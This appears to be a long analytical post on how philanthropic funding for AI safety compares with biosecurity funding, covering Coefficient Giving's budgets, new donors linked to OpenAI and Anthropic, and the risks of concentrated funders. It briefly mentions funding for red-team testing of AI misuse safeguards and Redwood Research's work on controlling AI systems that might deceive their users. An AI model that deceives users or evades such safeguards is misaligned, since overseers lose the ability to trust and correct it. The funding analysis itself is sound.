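Some of the increase reflects a wider definition of AI safety spending. The 2023 figure is an outsider's count of AI safety grants, whereas Oehlsen's total includes field-building, some of which Open Philanthropy used to list under community building. Adding all of the 2023 community-building money, roughly $48 million, to that year's AI grants raises the 2023 ratio to 2.5. Even with this adjustment, which is surely too generous, the ratio would still have more than doubled by 2024.

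Outside counts also miss grants that Coefficient Giving publishes late or never. Jacco, who updated *Historical EA funding data* in 2025, revised the tally after a commenter warned that the public database might lack as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The gap should be smaller for 2023, because those grants had at least a year to appear before the count. Still, missing grants and the wider definition could together explain much of the jump. Funding probably did shift towards AI, but the rise could have been anywhere from modest to fourfold.

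### What the AI total may leave out

Oehlsen's description of the AI total doesn't mention policy, and she refers separately in her post to Caleb Watney, whom she hired to lead AI policy work in Washington. As Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy, Watney is in charge of US AI policy, government relations and a fund that promotes economic growth. The AI total may therefore exclude grants to think tanks and campaigns for legislation. It is hard to tell which grants the total includes, because Oehlsen also celebrates a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and doesn't clearly belong under technical safety, security or field-building.

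The biosecurity total probably includes policy grants, because Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for biosecurity projects lists policy and advocacy as one of its four main categories. If the AI total excludes policy grants, the published ratios understate AI's lead. For example, $60 million in omitted AI policy grants would raise the 2024 ratio from 5.6 to 7.6.

### Where AI safety ends and biosecurity begins

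AI has become one of the main arguments for funding biosecurity. The call for proposals lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest biological threats, and much of the work it would fund is on AI models. One suggested project is an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards against misuse. Others would improve the classifiers that detect users seeking help with a weapon, or measure how quickly freely downloadable models catch up on dangerous biological skills. All of these projects would also fit within an AI safety funder's remit.

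Money also goes from AI programmes to biosecurity. The charitable foundation that owns part of OpenAI pays for the detection of new pathogens through a programme called AI Resilience. Some funders outside effective altruism also support work that involves both causes. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to study how well AI models' benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities in biology, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. That grant could reasonably count as funding for either cause.

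Classifying a single grant differently can noticeably change the ratio. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* labels an August 2024 grant of $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but Coefficient Giving lists it under biosecurity. If the $30 million for biosecurity in 2024 includes this grant, moving it to AI would raise that year's ratio from 5.6 to about 7.

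### Why the budgets grew

Oehlsen gives two main reasons for spending more and faster. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She says she now expects it sooner than she used to because of rapid progress in model capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of the tools. She is uncertain about the dates and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. Claire Zabel, a longtime grantmaker, now runs a team that plans for an early arrival.

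The second reason is that Oehlsen expects many new donors. She argues that funders should therefore give more now, rather than hold back and let the new donors pay, because organisations need time to hire people and make plans. If they wait to expand, large donations may arrive before anyone can spend them sensibly. This argument applies to any field where funders expect new money, and Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animals.

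Technical AI safety research had another reason to grow because, according to Berger's letter, better models made useful safety experiments easier to run. By early 2025, the field had enough promising research directions and was mainly short of money and people. The technical team invited proposals on the directions it cared about most and made more than 200 grants that year.

Shorter AI timelines alone should have shifted the budgets further towards AI. In the simple model with logarithmic returns, the ratio of AI to biosecurity spending doesn't depend on the total budget, but it should rise if a funder becomes more worried about AI and no more worried about pandemics. The ratio didn't rise in 2025. One explanation is that the same AI progress made engineered pandemics look more likely, which raised the value of biosecurity too. Another is that both budgets grew as fast as staff could find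 good grants, in which case the ratio is weak evidence of anyone's view of the risks. Two years of totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The growth in biosecurity funding did not help every part of the field equally. The 2026 call for proposals puts genetic sequencing for outbreak detection and germicidal ultraviolet light outside the team's core priorities, although Open Philanthropy had earlier funded both. Applicants in those areas had to meet a higher standard even though the team was giving more than planned. It had initially expected to give more than $100 million that year and had passed $150 million by September.

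### Fewer sign-offs and much larger grants

Coefficient Giving did not expect its AI budget to grow this fast. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some staff would be busy creating new organisations. Six months later, Oehlsen projected that AI giving would reach nearly three times the 2025 total.

This is partly because each decision now takes less time. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the team has shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. The technical safety team tried a simpler approval process in 2025, and other teams then considered copying it. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, 12 days after first speaking to him. He plans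 an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

With fewer reviewers, a funder is more likely to miss a weak plan or a conflict of interest. The FTX Future Fund typically approved its regrantors' choices within 72 hours, but most of those grants were far smaller than Tsimerman's. It is too early to judge whether Coefficient Giving's quicker decisions have led to worse grants.

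Larger grants also let the same staff move more money. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous research on alignment.

That one grant is about as large as everything biosecurity had received in 2026 by September. It is more than biosecurity received in 2024 and 2025 combined ($95 million), and slightly more than the total of all technical AI safety grants in 2025.

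Grants of this size usually cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. Each grant is larger than the whole biosecurity budget for 2025, but they average about $35 million and $23 million a year. The $1 billion projected for 2026 therefore includes money for work in later years, as the founding grant to the Georgetown centre did in 2019. Biosecurity's total may also include multi-year grants, but Oehlsen gives no examples.

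Very large grants suit a field with organisations that can spend them. AI safety has several established laboratories, and Oehlsen sees many potential founders among the staff of leading AI companies. Her team launched Project Tailwind in September to find founders for ambitious AI safety organisations. The biosecurity call suggested that applicants propose something similar on a smaller scale, such as an incubator or a programme to match co-founders.

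### The shortage of grantmakers

Oehlsen says staff time is the main limit on how much good her team can do. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving expected a newly hired AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, a $1 billion budget would require 10 to 33 grantmakers. The organisation extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and it had often hired fewer people than planned.

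Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Berger wrote that some candidates thought they could be about equally useful working on safety at a large AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving won't match those salaries, but it has considered raising its own.

The shortage affected who could apply. The AI team closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. The biosecurity team's call closed in May, with no date set for another. The team still accepted proposals by email, but warned that it would have a high bar and would not answer all of them. Applicants without contacts in either field could therefore find it harder to get their proposals considered, even though budgets were growing quickly.

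One critic, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, doubted that a shortage of staff time was the real obstacle. He named five AI organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and noted that the fund hires temporary grantmakers who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. A senior Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants to depend less on one donor, or because its additional work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar. Staff may also have funded it too recently to reassess it, or not yet have reached it in the queue.

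Only the last two reasons are staff shortages, so the critic has a point about some of the money. But giving five known groups $10 million each would use only 5% of the year's AI budget. Finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't yet exist takes much longer, and the AI team wants to put most of its new staff time into this.

Hiring may also influence the balance between the causes. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page lists seven programme officers and associates, counting the managing director but not research and operations staff. If the page is current, they had directed an average of more than $21 million each by September. If grantmakers in both fields direct similar sums, the ratio between the budgets will depend heavily on how many people each team recruits.

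### How far the donor base has widened

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million, or about 20%, from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger reported that total giving had risen by over 50% in a year and outside money had more than doubled, which implies that outside donors provided roughly 15% in 2024. Good Ventures withdrew from several areas of work in 2024 but still increased its contribution from around $570 million that year to $800 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving also expanded the team that works with other donors from two people to ten.

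It is unclear how much of the $200 million went to AI safety or biosecurity. Some of Coefficient Giving's multi-donor projects concern neither, such as a fund for a Strep A vaccine. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion in AI grants that year, and dozens of other funders they advise to add more. On that forecast, the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune would pay for nearly all of the growth in AI grants.

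Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main alternative before these donors appeared, gives an even larger share of its money to AI. In 2025 it allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations, of which roughly $29 million (86%) went to AI and $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity. The rest went to other causes, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics. These shares are estimates based on what each organisation does. Some organisations work in more than one area, so the fund gave AI between 10 and 14 times as much as biosecurity, depending on how their grants are divided. It seems to have supported a wider range of causes in earlier years, including nuclear risk, but there is no equally careful breakdown for those years.

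The fund's AI giving has stayed near its 2023 level of $30 million, while Coefficient Giving's has risen sharply. The fund's share of their combined AI giving fell from about 40% in 2023 to about 8% in 2025, although the wider definition of Coefficient Giving's total exaggerates the fall. The fund's biosecurity giving was only 4% of Coefficient Giving's. Together, the two funders gave 5.6 times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2025, close to Coefficient Giving's own ratio.

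### Money from OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that holds about 26% of OpenAI, could become a larger donor than Good Ventures. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion. The foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, but in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion that year. It also recruited Jacob Trefethen, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, to lead its life sciences work.

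Its money for biosecurity comes mainly through the AI Resilience programme. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. He doesn't say how much each will receive. An equal division would give biosecurity about $33 million, half of what Coefficient Giving gave the field in 2025.

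One grant has a published amount. The foundation gave SecureBio's detection team $17.2 million, according to SecureBio's *building a three day early warning*. The team looks for unknown pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. It aims to get usable results three days after collecting a sample, down from fourteen, and to take swabs in three more cities. The grant equals about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's 2025 biosecurity budget and is over four times an earlier $4 million general-support grant from Open Philanthropy to SecureBio. It supports a kind of work that Coefficient Giving now places outside its core priorities.

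Taking the money gave SecureBio a conflict of interest, because another of its teams tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon. When SecureBio staff first discussed a possible grant, some suggested that OpenAI might start by not making models that could do that. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection and places no limits on what its staff publish. The testing team has separate leaders and a separate budget. These arrangements reduce the conflict but can't remove it while both teams belong to one organisation.

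Counting the OpenAI Foundation's health research grants as biosecurity funding would inflate the field's total several times over. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, starting with Alzheimer's disease, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. On the AI side, the foundation added Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, to its board in September.

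OpenAI itself also supports biosecurity, mostly in ways other than large grants. It led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, and had backed the biosecurity software company Valthos a month earlier, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Its Rosalind Biodefense programme gives approved developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model.

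OpenAI's direct grants are much smaller. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that the company selected the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, to develop an international system for sharing warnings about AI-related biological threats. It was one of 14 recipients. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026), they will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

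OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing credits to a new AI biosecurity lab in Britain. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government is putting in £100 million and the companies will add up to £200 million in credits and model access. The lab can use the credits to analyse data or design experiments, but not to pay salaries or buy equipment. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their stated value.

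### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised far more money than anyone has yet given to AI safety or biosecurity. The company was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to place 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, in an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, these promises together cover about a fifth of the company.

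It is unclear how much of this money will go to biosecurity, or how much Anthropic's founders and staff have already given to it. Many of them have close ties to effective altruism, so biosecurity, AI safety, global health and animal welfare are all plausible beneficiaries. Even a very small share would greatly increase biosecurity funding, since 0.06% of the founders' pledge would match Coefficient Giving's entire 2025 biosecurity budget. Matching its 2025 AI budget would take 0.3%.

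Little of the money could arrive at once. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the value of the pledges will depend on the share price. Moskovitz and Tuna, who already dominate funding for these causes, were also early investors in Anthropic. They transferred their stake to a non-profit in 2025, so some of the gains from Anthropic's growth may reach these causes through their giving as well.

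Outsiders may find it hard to follow what the Public Benefit Fund does because Anthropic is setting it up as a wholly owned limited liability company. Unlike a private foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities but will decide how much detail to give.

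## Whether dependence on a few funders makes the shift toward AI fragile

A shift that depends on a few funders can be fragile in two ways. It might not last if one of them loses its money, leaves the field or changes its priorities. It might also be a mistake, because few people made the decision and many others rely on those few for income. A mistaken policy can last for decades if its donors are rich and confident, and a donor's bankruptcy can end a well-founded programme within days.

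### A smaller budget and a change of priorities

Coefficient Giving could cut its AI grants because it had less money overall or because it came to think AI mattered less. Only the second would greatly change the balance between AI and biosecurity. The table starts from the 2025 giving of Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and every row keeps SFF's giving at about $29 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity.

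| What Coefficient Giving does | AI safety ($M) | Biosecurity ($M) | AI-to-biosecurity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 2025 budgets | 380 | 68 | 5.6 |
| Halves all its giving | 205 | 35 | 5.8 |
| Halves only its AI giving | 205 | 68 | 3.0 |
| Moves half its AI giving to biosecurity | 205 | 243 | 0.8 |
| Leaves both fields | 29 | 2.6 | 11 |

An even cut slightly raises the ratio, because SFF favours AI even more strongly and would supply a larger share of what was left. If Coefficient Giving keeps a fraction s of its 2025 giving, the combined ratio is

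(351s + 29.4) / (65s + 2.6).

The tilt toward AI can survive a collapse of both fields. The ratio is 5.6 when s is 1 and rises to about 11 when s is 0. AI would then have a bigger lead than ever, but AI safety would have lost 92% of the two funders' money and biosecurity 96%.

If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would change directly. To restore the pre-2022 ratio of about two to one in AI's favor, it would have to cut its AI budget by 70% or nearly triple its biosecurity budget. Moving half its AI money to biosecurity would give biosecurity the larger budget, but biosecurity groups could hardly spend almost four times as much within a year.

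Cuts might not be spread evenly. Coefficient Giving has promised some AI organisations money for two or three years. If it kept those promises in a year when it had less to give, the cuts would fall on the groups whose grants were up for renewal.

The example also omits the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff, smaller grantmakers such as Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, governments, and the AI companies' own safety teams. The OpenAI Foundation could change the result most. An equal split of its announced grants would give $33 million to biosecurity and $33 million to making AI models safe. The ratio would then be 4.1 if Coefficient Giving kept its funding at the full level and 3.5 if it halved all its funding.

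Coefficient Giving also has more than one donor. Good Ventures supplied about 80% of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, so if Good Ventures alone halved its contribution, the total would fall by about 40%.

### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and, by default, stop expanding into new causes for the time being. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it closed no whole programme. It planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere. It explained that every new cause took its leaders' time and that it had expanded too quickly for them to keep up. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

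Exits of this size could barely change the balance between AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's 2024 ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would have fallen from 5.6 to 5.0 if AI alone had lost a tenth of its funding, and risen to 6.2 if biosecurity alone had lost a tenth.

The percentages are less reassuring in dollars. Good Ventures gave around $570 million in 2024, so 5% is about $28 million, almost as much as Open Philanthropy gave to all of biosecurity that year. Two donors could stop funding a field of that size by changing only about 5% of their giving, and although they chose not to, only their own intentions prevent it.

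Answering questions about the decision in an online discussion, Moskovitz said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than capital, and he objected when readers reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. He also thought AI safety deserved more of those scarce resources from Good Ventures at that time, but he made no similar remark about biosecurity.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it would stop funding. Commenters worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work in these areas. According to a commenter in the thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another donor, The Navigation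 Fund, promised to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare research through 2026. Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals, and it had raised some money for its work on digital minds but had no long-term commitments.

According to the same thread, Open Philanthropy cut off funding to Lightcone, one of its grantees. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided nearly anything right of centre in American politics. Another commenter called this false, and readers who searched the public grant lists could not settle the dispute.

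By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed course and was again open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. This helps groups that apply now, but any organisation that had closed in the meantime would not benefit. When Good Ventures began withdrawing from some areas, Open Philanthropy's chief executive apologised to grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks.

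### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security is an example of a dominant funder leaving a field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page lists $460 million in giving over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. By its own estimate, the foundation supplied around 45% of philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* dates the decision to leave to the end of 2020. The foundation then spent about $30 million on a final round of grants.

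In 2015 MacArthur set a goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, despite evidence that grantees had achieved a lot in other areas. The association was a grantee, so it had reason to stress those achievements. But the outside evaluation behind the decision assessed only MacArthur's nuclear material strategy, not its nuclear grantmaking in general. MacArthur also had a new president, who was reviewing its programmes.

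The MacArthur Foundation's final grants included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations it considered essential to the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of them had secured some replacement money. Most still worried about whether they could continue as before, a couple spoke of a crisis and a couple felt confident. A few grantees in another part of the programme had seen women and people of colour who were new to the field leave first, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show the full effect.

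Estimates made during the wind-down assumed that new donors would arrive. In June 2022, Toma (2022) projected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new donors such as Longview. But Longview's nuclear grantmaking depended partly on a $15 million grant from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November. The estimate therefore counted on a donor whose own funding was insecure, though it is unclear how much of the grant Longview had received by then.

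FTX's grantees had no warning of its collapse. MacArthur's nuclear grantees had about three years' notice that their funding would end, and they still struggled. Biosecurity groups would probably struggle more if Coefficient Giving left, because they depend on it more than nuclear groups depended on MacArthur. AI safety would lose a similar share of its grants, but it has more potential donors.

MacArthur's goal with a deadline also suggests how a funder's enthusiasm for AI could end. Coefficient Giving is spending quickly partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If it doesn't, a new leader might ask why the budget is so large. Coefficient Giving has partly guarded against this by planning most of its AI teams' work for a range of possible arrival dates.

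### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many of the donors who could reduce this dependence, including the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff, owe their wealth to AI companies. Some of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving may also depend on Anthropic's success.

Having several donors protects a field only if they are unlikely to lose their money together. Suppose each of three donors has a 20% chance of having to halve its giving next year. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all three must do so is 0.8%. If their fortunes all depend on AI shares and would fall in the same slump, that chance could approach 20%.

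Tying AI safety funding to AI shares has an advantage, because donors have more to give if AI advances quickly, when the work is most urgent, and less if progress stalls, when there is more time. But funding wouldn't always track urgency this way, since competition could wipe out AI companies' profits while their models kept improving.

A fall in AI shares would reduce funding for biosecurity as well as AI safety, but the need for biosecurity would fall less. The threat from AI tools might shrink, but a government's secret weapons programme would be just as dangerous. A biosecurity group that wants secure funding therefore has more reason than an AI safety group to look for donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI.

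Donors who own AI shares may also have a financial interest in what their grantees recommend. If a think tank persuades a government to delay new models, such a donor could lose far more than the grant. Donors might accept that loss, and some Anthropic staff joined the company because they worried about AI. But applicants may still choose topics that don't threaten donors' shares. The OpenAI Foundation's largest known biosecurity grant pays SecureBio to detect outbreaks rather than to test models for dangerous knowledge. Detecting outbreaks threatens no AI company's business, but one grant isn't enough to establish a pattern.

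New donors could also bring new opinions. If thousands of Anthropic employees each decided for themselves, they would probably divide their money in many different ways. But some will want advice, and Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of funders on AI. If new donors follow its advice, the field will depend less on one fortune but will still rely on Coefficient Giving's judgement.

People who discussed Good Ventures' exits disagreed about how to avoid this. Habryka thought a new large donor should set up a separate organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would otherwise keep Good Ventures' reputation in mind. Moskovitz hoped that other donors would join Open Philanthropy and reduce his influence, and said he would be happy to leave its board. Another commenter suggested that Good Ventures give an independent grantmaker a large one-time sum. Moskovitz had proposed this himself,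 but his team had told him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants.

### Whether agreement is good evidence

Many people in effective altruism agree that AI deserves the larger share. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently and if those who disagree feel free to say so.

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a later book version (2024), they criticise a "techno-utopian" approach that defines catastrophe by the loss of a hugely valuable future. They argue that most people do not share the approach's values and that it suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risks.

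This criticism applies to the standard longtermists use to compare AI and biosecurity. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent deaths among people alive today might give pandemics more weight, but could still put AI first if they thought it likely to kill most people soon.

Cremer also described the paper's reception in a post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and the published text was the 28th version. Some senior scholars privately warned that researchers who criticised central figures could lose their funding, and some people tried to stop publication. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified. They objected to a field in which "a handful of wealthy donors and their advisors" set the direction. They wanted large funding bodies broken up and more people involved in funding decisions.

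*Doing EA Better*, a January 2023 critique by the anonymous group ConcernedEAs, came from people in the position Cremer described. Most of them were living on insecure grants, or on savings while they applied for funding. The group believed that funders sincerely welcomed criticism, but noticed that few projects with deeply critical or unorthodox views won grants. It planned to stay anonymous until funders gave something up to show that critics were safe.

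Agreement is weaker evidence when people share advisers, because several of them may be repeating one judgement. Suppose a well-informed person's support for a larger AI budget doubles the odds that the larger budget is right. If five such people reach that view independently, the odds rise 32-fold, but they only double if four of the five took the view from the other one.

Dependence on grants further weakens researchers' apparent support as evidence that AI deserves its larger share, because outsiders hear only some of the disagreement. A biosecurity researcher who thinks AI gets too much has to say so to the organisation that pays for most of the field. If 12 of 20 researchers support AI's larger share and eight oppose it, but six of the opponents keep quiet while they wait for grant decisions, the public hears 12 people in favour and two against.

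The circle of advisers was small. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) named 17 people, including himself, as a minimum list of senior figures in effective altruism, and said they talked to one another fairly regularly. All had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures. The list included Karnofsky, Berger and Zabel of Open Philanthropy, and Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund. MacAskill also thought it fairly common for people to choose a field because they believed better-informed people considered it important, without fully understanding why.

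This criticism applies to biosecurity as well as AI, since the same funders built both fields and many of the same advisers support both. It is a reason to have less trust in how the funders divided money between the two fields, but it doesn't establish that AI gets too much.

### The case for a few decision-makers

Several funders replied to Cremer directly. MacAskill offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism's ideas or help critics in other ways. Open Philanthropy staff said that anyone who had warned of a backlash did not speak for them, and the head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, also wanted to fund critiques. These promises are a good answer to the fear of deliberate punishment, but grantmakers may still honestly find proposals more convincing when they start from the grantmakers' own assumptions.

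One commenter thought the paper covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. He said funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making poor arguments, but admitted it is hard to tell poor criticism from criticism that merely challenges the prevailing view. Grantmakers who hold the prevailing view have to make that distinction themselves, which is why critics want someone else involved.

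A stronger argument for letting small groups decide is that grantmakers need expertise most voters and donors lack, for example to compare a proposed AI experiment with a new method of detecting viruses. Charities also can't use market prices to learn which services people need most. Some details of biological threats are too dangerous to discuss openly, so a public debate over biosecurity grants would have to leave out some of the evidence. MacAskill lists both points in favour of centralisation, and adds that a central body can stop a harmful project that only one enthusiastic person wants to fund.

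These arguments are stronger for expert review of individual grants than for letting a few people set the balance between fields. Virologists can judge a test for viruses, but their expertise doesn't extend to comparing an engineered pandemic with a loss of control over AI. A larger group could debate that comparison without seeing any dangerous details.

A small group can also decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million within 12 days, and a committee representing many donors and researchers would probably have taken longer. Speed is valuable if AI is advancing rapidly, but it also lets funders spend more money on a mistaken judgement before anyone corrects it.

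Defenders of concentrated funding can also cite early bets on causes that other funders had ignored and that a committee needing broad agreement might have rejected. Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the risk seriously. Coefficient Giving compares this with early support for the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing. In the 2010s, Berger made small grants to some of the movement's first organisations, enough to make Open Philanthropy its largest funder. Grantees later helped to win housing reforms in New York and California.

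The record supports the claim that a small group can spot neglected causes. But Berger chose these examples because they had succeeded, and a fair test would also count the early bets that failed. Even when a group finds a good cause, that doesn't show how much money the cause should receive ten years later. Berger says that people who expected advanced AI to arrive soon have made much more accurate predictions than he did. That is evidence for their judgement about timing, but they could still be wrong about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how much grants can reduce the danger.

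In his 2023 post, MacAskill leaned towards decentralisation, with a lot of uncertainty. He wanted more large donors, new regranting programmes and more people giving from their own earnings. His main concerns were that a centralised movement would become rigid and lose the benefits of competition, and that centralising further would be difficult in any case. He gave the example of climate economics, where one of the first serious researchers built a kind of model that other economists went on using for decades, although MacAskill thought such models inadequate. Early AI safety grants could have a similar influence, since they paid to train many of the people who now advise funders.

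Berger also warns against the belief that a funder has all the answers and needs only to fit grantees into its plan. A funder that pays for any good proposal can learn from people who see the problem differently. Coefficient Giving now wants to start more organisations itself, so its own view of what matters will affect more of the field. It also lost three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers in 2025, and may have fewer staff who can test that view. Berger says rebuilding a research team is a possible priority for 2026.

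### Three explanations of the shift

How far the shift depended on particular people also depends on what caused it. Three explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Coefficient Giving's own ratio | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's fall removed a funder that leaned towards biosecurity | Little change | The combined ratio rises once, in 2023 |
| A few leaders changed their minds | Rises soon after they do | Little change, unless they share advisers |
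| AI progress would have moved any funder | Rises as AI improves | They move towards AI as well |

FTX's collapse is consistent with the shift toward AI in 2023, when the main funders' combined ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding rose from about 1.7 to 2, although these estimates are rough. But most of the rise came in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's own ratio went from about 1.2 to 5.6, and the loss of FTX cannot directly explain that increase.

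If the Future Fund had survived and each year given what it had promised by June 2022, $20 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity, adding its grants to Open Philanthropy's actual ones would give a ratio of AI to biosecurity funding of about 1 in 2023, 3.1 in 2024 and 3.9 in 2025. AI's lead would have been smaller, but the ratio would still have roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. This calculation probably exaggerates FTX's effect, because the fund was moving towards AI before it failed.

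The timing also fits poorly with the idea that leaders changed their minds. Karnofsky, who had set the bar for both fields, went on leave in March 2023, and Open Philanthropy's ratio did not clearly rise that year. Oehlsen took charge of both fields in early 2025, after the jump. Berger was already chief executive in 2024, but he wrote in March 2026 that AI progress had struck him most over the previous year, especially the last couple of months. Moskovitz's comments fit better, since he said in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' limited attention. But he was explaining which areas Good Ventures would leave, and did not say that he had raised the AI budget. A programme lead could also have changed their mind without announcing it.

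AI progress could explain the overall shift toward AI safety. Tallinn's SFF greatly increased its AI giving in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the British government announced its AI taskforce the same year. But Tallinn may also have been replacing FTX's money, and his fund's AI giving then stayed roughly level through 2025 while AI kept improving. Coefficient Giving still supplied most of the grants for AI safety in 2025, so AI progress had not led every large foundation to shift toward the field.

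Coefficient Giving's nearly flat ratio in 2025 is another problem for this explanation. The flat ratio would fit if AI progress had also made engineered pandemics look more likely, but an explanation that fits both a rising ratio and a flat one is hard to test.

Berger says better models made useful experiments easier to run. If so, funding for technical safety research should have grown faster than the rest of the AI budget, and in 2025 it did. Any funder of AI safety could have noticed these research opportunities, whatever it thought about when transformative AI would arrive.

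If most of the apparent jump in 2024 comes from the wider definition of AI safety and the grants missing from outside counts, less of it is left for the three explanations to account for.

The effect of AI progress on funding is hard to separate from the effect of funders changing their minds, because progress affects a budget only when someone who controls money responds to it. The best available test is to compare different people making funding decisions at the same time. In early 2022, the Future Fund's regrantors strongly favoured AI while its staff favoured biosecurity, though the two groups handled different kinds of grants. In 2025, SFF's ratio of AI to biosecurity funding was about twice Coefficient Giving's.

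AI progress probably pushed funders towards AI safety, but their leaders decided how far to shift, and FTX's collapse left biosecurity without a second large donor. Both funders with good figures for 2025 strongly favoured AI safety, but their advisers come from overlapping circles, so they may not have reached that view independently. A funder with the same information and different advisers could reasonably have given AI safety three times as much as biosecurity, or ten times as much.
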